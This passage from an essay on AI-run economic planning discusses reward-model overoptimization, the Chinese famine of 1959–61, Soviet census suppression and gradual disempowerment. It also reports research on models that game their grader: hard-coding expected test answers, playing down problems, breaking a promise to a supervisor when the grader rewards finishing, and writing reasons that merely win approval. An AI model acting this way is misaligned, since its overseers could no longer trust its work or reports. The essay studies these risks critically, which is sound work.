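| 16.5 | 16.5 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The score rises at every step. True welfare rises at first, because the town was short of housing and food, but then falls and ends below where it started. The last thousand hours taken from care add 0.1 to the score and lower true welfare by 0.9. A weak planner that stopped at the second row would have looked like a success.

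Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under their assumptions, optimization drives everything the score omits down to its lowest possible level. Their main assumption is that all the things people value compete for the same resources. In practice, these things can also depend on one another. If builders stayed at home whenever nobody else could look after their parents, the planner would maintain as much care as housing construction required, but no more.

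Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in language models in 2022. They used a large model in place of human judges and trained smaller "reward models" to predict its verdicts. Then they optimized another language model to score well with the reward models. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the true score followed

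*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 2 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score climbs to 4 when *d* is 4 and is back to zero when *d* is 8, while the predicted score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, gave a curve of a slightly different shape. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. Better knowledge of the goal thus allows more optimization before the harm begins, which is encouraging for a planner with good data. But the experimenters could see the peak only because they had the true score to compare with.

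### Models that learn to please their grader

These results concern a machine that faithfully pursues a faulty goal. In the past two years, researchers have found that training can also give a model a different goal, which is to satisfy whatever is grading it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists some things current systems do to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program and playing down problems.

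A model that tries to satisfy its grader is hard to tell from one that tries to do what its developers want, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader and developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task turned out to require it.

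Late in training, the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In a similar test with harmless choices of coding style, models became more inclined during training to follow the grader against users or the leadership. Their preferences between users, the leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient to authority in general. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a test in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

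The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that whether reinforcement learning produces grader-pleasing depends on how developers train the model.

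*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price devised for natural selection. The paper applies it to traits that spread in training even though the reward never targeted them. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of an AI planner's draft plans sound confident and half sound cautious, and that both kinds are equally accurate. Nobody has asked for confidence, but officials approve 60 percent of the confident drafts and 40 percent of the cautious ones. If training reproduces drafts in proportion to approval, the confident share rises from 50 percent to 60 after one round, 69 after two and 77 after three.

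Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader wants helps on every task, unlike a trick for passing one kind of test. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare to begin with. Anyone training an AI planner to run farms, railways and hospitals would give it extremely varied tasks. If the prediction is right, that training could teach it to produce plans that evaluators approve of, whatever goal its designers had written down.

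### Learning the goal from what people do

One proposed remedy is to skip the written goal and have the planner infer what people want from their behaviour. Volkonskii's criterion of user demand was an early version, and the shops Cockshott and Cottrell proposed work on the same principle. This approach works well for goods like bread and coats, which people buy often and can judge for themselves.

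Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want. A man who buys cigarettes every day and keeps trying to quit may want to smoke or may want help to stop. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of goals and mistakes, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right one. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, so the planner needs some assumption about when people are mistaken.

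The plan also shapes the wants that the planner is trying to learn. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, argue that central planning gives people too little opportunity to manage their own work, even when the public sets the goal democratically. In their model, the error compounds once preferences adapt. People who never organize their own work may come to want that less, and a planner that learned from their choices would then offer them even less of it.

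### A planner that is unsure of the goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2016 that a machine should be uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose an AI planner thinks a dam has a 60 percent chance of benefiting a valley by 60 million rubles and a 40 percent chance of doing 70 million rubles' worth of harm, depending on how much the residents care about the land. Building it at once has an expected value of 8 million rubles. If the planner asks the residents first and they always answer correctly, it builds the dam only when the dam would be beneficial, and the expected value rises to 36 million. Asking is better unless the residents would answer wrongly more than about 44 percent of the time.

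Kornai's planners in Hungary similarly had to learn what the leaders wanted from their comments on successive drafts. Gosplan, by contrast, wanted plans to be orders. The evidence for the method so far is mostly mathematical, and the mathematics usually assumes a single person with a definite goal. If half the people in the valley want the dam and half do not, the planner may know what everyone wants and still not know what to do.

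### Stopping early and setting limits

A planner could also settle for a plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In the town example, stopping at a score of 6.6 would have given the best result. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a more formal method, which is to choose at random from the best tenth of the plans that ordinary officials might draw up. If officials would draw up a disastrous plan once in a thousand times, this method would choose one at most once in a hundred times.

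The Soviet record offers only a weak parallel. Katsenelinboigen describes a group under E. Z. Maiminas that looked for "effective" rather than optimal planning in the 1970s, but the group was worried that the economy was unpredictable, not that the goal might be wrong. Gao's curves are better evidence that restraint in optimizing helps. They also show the weakness of restraint, which is that nobody knows where to stop without the true score. Stopping too early would have left the town short of housing.

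Hard limits have a much closer parallel in planning. Kornai entered the Hungarian leaders' known targets as fixed requirements, and PJM requires a reserve of power whatever it costs. If the town in the example insisted on at least 9,000 hours of care, the planner would provide exactly 9,000 and split the rest equally between housing and food. Welfare would come within 0.02 of the best possible. The town could also see from the limit's shadow price how much housing and food it was giving up. Shalizi notes that planners could treat pollution the same way.

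A limit protects only what somebody thought to list, and it must refer to something inspectors can check. If the town also cared about its river but set no limit for it, the planner would take whatever it could from the river. The planner might also meet the care requirement with 9,000 hours of bad care.

### Revising the goal as the plan unfolds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy was to let people keep changing the score while the machine works. They proved that this can lead to much better results if people update the score often enough. Suppose the planner moves a thousand hours a month, and each month the townspeople say which service they would most like to expand and which they would least mind cutting. Starting from 25,000 hours of care, the planner would shift work into housing and food until all three had 11,000, which is the best plan, and nobody would have to write down the square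 roots.

Letting the public revise the plan also answers much of Shalizi's argument, since people only have to compare the plan they are living under with a slightly different one. Soviet officials revised plans constantly too, but in response to shortages and orders from above. Feeding America is a better precedent, because when it was clear that food banks were getting the wrong food, it replaced its formula even though the formula was working as intended.

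The method works only if each step is small enough to undo and people notice its effects in time. The townspeople can ask next month to have a thousand hours of care restored, but a vote comes too late once the planner has flooded a valley or changed what a generation of children learned at school.

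## Who corrects a planner that is wrong?

Voters can revise a plan only if they can find out what it is doing and someone in power will act on their complaints. China had neither safeguard in 1959. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes the famine that followed as the deadliest in history and cites estimates of 16.5 million to 45 million deaths over three years. Studies that average a planned economy's losses over decades can miss this kind of danger.

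### Grain that existed on paper

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. The state had merged private farms into collectives, and it now moved many farm workers into industry. It banned people from trading or storing grain privately, and peasants ate in communal kitchens. Each autumn officials collected grain to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and fill the state's reserves.

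Many local leaders reported more grain than they had. A purge in 1957 had sent able officials, including statisticians, to "re-education", and those who kept their posts had good reason to show enthusiasm. Their reports made it look safe to collect large amounts. The state's share of the harvest rose by 24 percent in 1958 and by another 28 percent in 1959, even though output per person fell by 15 percent that year. Villages ran out of stored grain early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

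In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned a party meeting in Lushan that famine was possible. He is the only senior leader known to have done so. Others replied that if harvests had fallen, the cause was lax enforcement of the collective system. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against officials who shared his doubts. A committee of about seven people made nearly all decisions about grain collection, and Mao had cut its meetings from two a week to six a year.

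The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960. It then let families cook for themselves and plant sweet potatoes, and it sometimes ignored the black market in food. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the villages, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and China began to import more grain than it exported. The government could have taken most of these steps a year or more earlier.

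### Why the productive regions suffered most

Meng and colleagues calculate that after the 1959 collections the villages still had enough grain for 2,329 calories per person a day, almost three times the 804 they estimate people needed to stay alive. With that much grain, so many people could have starved only if some villages had far less than others. Death rates were higher where the land was more productive.

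Their proposed explanation is that officials decided in advance how much to collect from each region and did not adjust the amount after the harvest. Auditing a harvest often took more than a year, so the targets relied on figures at least two years old. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food, and one year in five both harvests fall by 20 percent. The state collects enough that the regions and the city each end up with the same amount on average.

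| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Collected by the state | 106 | 29 | 0 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

The bad harvest comes to 336 tons, or 112 for each place, so nobody has to starve. But region A, which grows the most, ends up with too little. If *E* is a region's expected harvest, *H* its actual harvest and *b* the amount the state means to leave there, officials collect *E* − *b* and the region keeps

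*H* − (*E* − *b*) = *b* − (*E* − *H*)

The whole shortfall, *E* − *H*, comes out of the villagers' food. A productive region has a bigger harvest to lose, so its shortfall is usually bigger.

Harvest reports from those years are unreliable, so Meng and colleagues reconstructed each province's output from data such as weather, land area and rural population. They found that deaths rose with the harvest shortfall, and that differences in provinces' zeal for the Great Leap explained much less. By their rough calculation, inflexible grain collection accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Inflated reports would have made the famine worse by raising the expected harvest.

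Inflexibility was also meant to protect the state against dishonest reports. Local leaders knew their harvests better than Beijing did, and they lied in both directions. Some under-reported to keep grain for their villages or themselves, and others over-reported to win favour. If the state commits to taking a fixed amount, neither lie changes how much it takes. Fixing targets in advance is also a remedy for the ratchet effect. In China, however, it made it harder for the state to respond when a report was true.

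An AI planner could escape much of this dilemma by measuring harvests itself, for example from satellite images, and adjusting the collections within days. This supports the view that planners lacked data and computing power. But better measurement would not have helped with leaders who had heard Peng's warning and rejected it.

Lower-level officials may also have had reasons to take too much grain. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with those run by alternate members, who ranked lower and had more to gain from promotion. Under alternate members, excess grain collection was about 3 percent higher, which was associated with about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. Political rank explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

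In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article behind these figures, warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. A 2014 follow-up, Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials ranked just above and just below the line between the two groups, and found a gap in grain collection three times the average gap. This supports the original idea, but Kung was also one of the article's two authors.

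### The census of 1937

The Soviet leadership had earlier destroyed some of the best evidence about its own famine. Stalin told a party congress in 1934 that the country had 168 million people. The state's statisticians took a census in January 1937, and the next month their chief, Ivan Kraval', reported a total of 162,003,225 to Stalin and the head of government, Vyacheslav Molotov. In the report, translated as *1937 - Report on the Census*, he blamed the gap on "steeply inflated" running figures and badly organized offices for registering births and deaths.

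Even this report did not mention the famine of 1932–33. It grouped rural Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other farming regions among those with poor population figures, and pointed to resistance to collective farming by *kulaks*, the state's name for richer peasants. A reader who did not know about the famine would have learned only that something had gone wrong in these regions.

The demographer Andrei Volkov (1997) writes that the census was fairly accurate and that this was probably why its organizers suffered. The authorities declared them enemies of the people and accused them of deliberately undercounting the population. The census had contradicted Stalin's claim that population grows fast under socialism. It had also found that more than half of people aged 16 and over called themselves religious, after years of campaigns against religion.

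The statisticians who ran the next census, in 1939, had seen what happened to their predecessors, and Volkov says their results came closer to what their superiors expected. The state announced a population of 170,467,186. Time magazine reported that the suppression of the 1937 count had raised doubts abroad about Soviet strength, and that the government had timed the new figures to counter those doubts. The public did not see the surviving 1937 data until 1990.

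The statistics office answered to Gosplan, so the people who measured the plan's results worked for the people who had drawn it up. An AI planner that collected all the data on its own performance would have the same conflict of interest if its developers rewarded it for good results, even if nobody threatened it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose 100 farming districts each decide how much grain to store, and each typically misjudges the right amount by 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, some store too much and others too little, and the total is off by only about 1 percent. If a single planner makes the same 10 percent mistake for all of them, the total is off by 10 percent. With *n* equal districts, the typical error in the total is

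*s* × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

where *s* is the typical error of one district and ρ is the correlation between districts' errors. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that everyone makes the same one.

The formula does not always favour the districts. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because they all read the same weather forecast, the total is typically off by about 7.1 percent, and adding more districts hardly helps. A planner whose better information keeps its typical error to 5 percent would then do better. But when that planner makes an unusually large mistake, no district has chosen differently in a way that could offset it.

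Errors cancel in practice only if grain can move. In the example from China, region B has a surplus of 7 tons in a bad year, and the city has a surplus of 34. Either surplus could cover region A's 6-ton shortage, but the state had banned private trade and stopped peasants from moving to where the food was.

Having several decision-makers also makes mistakes easier to recognize. If one district adjusts its grain collections after the harvest and its neighbour does not, people can compare the death rates. When every district follows the same rule, people lack that comparison and can mistake the harm done by a bad rule for bad luck. The Chinese government officially blamed the famine on bad weather.

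### Markets make shared mistakes too

Separate owners do not always judge independently. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank whose customers believe it is about to fail. Each customer acts alone, but they all withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Before 2008, many lenders and investors made the same bet that American house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, so ρ in the formula was high even though *n* was large.

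Markets have also let people starve. The economist Amartya Sen found that the Bengal famine of 1943 happened partly because rural labourers could not afford food from places that had a surplus. Prices may have shown where food was scarce, but the labourers still had too little money to buy it. Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about seventy million people in the twentieth century, more than 60 percent of them in non-market economies, which leaves up to 28 million deaths elsewhere.

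Sen also argued that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because a government that faces voters and newspapers has to act. Bengal had markets during the 1943 famine, but it was under colonial rule. India kept its markets after independence and has had no famine on that scale since. If Sen is right, people's ability to expose a government and remove it protects them from the worst mistakes more than markets do. A democracy that used an AI planner might keep that protection if the planner did not weaken it.

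### One model in every office

AI makes it easy to give every district the same planner, because a ministry can run thousands of copies of one model. Each office has good reason to choose the best available model, but when they all do, ρ moves towards 1.

If the model underestimates how much seed farmers must keep after a wet autumn, it will leave them too little in every district that had one. A second copy of the model that audits the plan will probably accept the figure, because it learned from the same data. In China, by contrast, one minister looked at the same situation as his colleagues and came to a different conclusion.

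The one advantage of shared errors is that they are quick to fix once somebody finds them. A developer could correct every copy overnight, whereas teaching a million farmers a better method might take years. A single model is therefore safest where mistakes show up early and do little damage, as in PJM's electricity dispatch, and most dangerous where the first clear sign of a mistake is a disaster.

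### When switching off costs too much

A society can also find a planner's mistake but depend on the planner too much to correct it. By 1959 Chinese villagers had no food stores of their own and depended on the communal kitchens, so they had little else to eat when a kitchen ran out. Dependence on an AI planner could build up without anyone banning the alternatives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that firms and workers will stop investing in human skills once they think AI will soon do the work, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid.

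Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI planner has a flaw that will reduce a country's output by 5 percent a year for the next ten years, a total loss of half a year's output. In the planner's first year, the country still has experienced managers and working markets. It would lose 2 percent of a year's output by going back to them, so the flaw is worth correcting. Twenty years later, the managers have retired and the markets have closed. If the same flaw appeared then, the country would lose 60 percent of a year's output by going back, more than it would lose to the flaw, so it would do better to put up with the flaw.

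A government could make a faulty planner less disruptive to switch off by always running part of the economy without it, much as hospitals test their backup generators. That would make the economy less efficient every year, and the backup might never be needed, so officials under pressure to save money would be tempted to drop the arrangement.

### From economic to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model shows when AI favours central ownership, also describe how economic power can become political power. Large firms can spend more on lobbying. If they also run the AI systems that people use to search for and summarize the news, they can influence what voters hear about them. Over time, people who expect AI to do the thinking may put less effort into their education and, as a result, take less part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on how the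 people with power are held to account than on centralization itself.

Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because both need human labour. Workers can strike, and a state that lives on their taxes has to keep them fairly content. If AI does the work and a state taxes AI profits instead, it has less reason to listen to its citizens. They call this gradual disempowerment because it can happen without a sudden takeover by an AI.

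In 1960, the Chinese government treated the peasants terribly, but it depended on them for grain and political support. It eventually sent workers back to the farms and lowered its grain collections from almost 30 percent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. A government with automated farms would have had less need to change its policies.

The argument also counts against relying on markets alone. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, which does not assume a single planner, competing firms separately make the same choice to hand decisions to AI, because firms that keep people in charge fall behind.

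Jedlička objects that this account includes the pressures that speed up disempowerment but omits those that would slow it. People who see their influence shrinking may organize, and the conflict could change how AI develops. Some resistance has already begun. City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* reports that more than 1,300 AI lab employees signed a letter calling for slower development, and it counts over 1,800 AI bills in American states.

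This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But resistance works best while the people resisting are still needed. Chinese peasants hid grain and ate unripe crops, which kept some alive but did not stop the collections. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the loss of bargaining power, people would have to resist before AI has replaced most of their work, while the harm is still hard to see.

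### What the remedies ask of those in power

An AI planner could test its rules before applying them everywhere. It might set grain quotas before the harvest in fifty counties, adjust them to the harvest in fifty others, and compare how people fared. One bad season would reveal the danger of fixed quotas while most of the country was still safe. But the government would have to let officials report a failed trial without losing their posts, and then give up a policy it had already praised. Trials also cannot settle a choice that a country makes only once, such as whether to dam its largest river.

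The planner could publish its data and reasoning so that outsiders could look for mistakes. Rulers would then have to protect people who found mistakes, and let a statistics office independent of the planner collect its own figures. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the published reasons had produced the plan, since a model trained to win approval may learn to write reasons that people like.

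Elections let people remove a planner without proving exactly where it went wrong. Hungry people can vote against a collection formula without understanding it. This works only if those in office accept defeat, keep the planner from shaping the news voters rely on, and maintain some other way of running the economy. Otherwise the system stays in place even when voters replace the ministers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention citizens' assemblies as another way to involve the public in important decisions, but an assembly can correct a planner only if the government has to follow its advice.

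Rival planners would let people make some of the comparisons that a single plan rules out. Different regions could use different planners, and people could move or vote to switch. The government would have to allow both and stop a successful planner from absorbing the others. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to existing tools, such as merger control and rules that let people take their data to a competitor. The data rules matter because companies that control data can keep new rivals out, as Daron Acemoglu notes in his Project Syndicate article. The planners would also need different developers and training data, or they would make the same mistakes. Even then, the country would lose some of the gains from coordination that made a single planner attractive.

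In the *City Journal* article, Adam Thierer warns that efforts to control AI can become a pretext for political control, and asks whose values the overseers would impose. The worry applies to all four remedies, since somebody has to run the trials, the statistics office and the elections. A constitution could reduce the risk by giving one body the power to stop the planner but not to give it orders. That body could still be wrong or lazy, but it would gain little from hiding the planner's failures.
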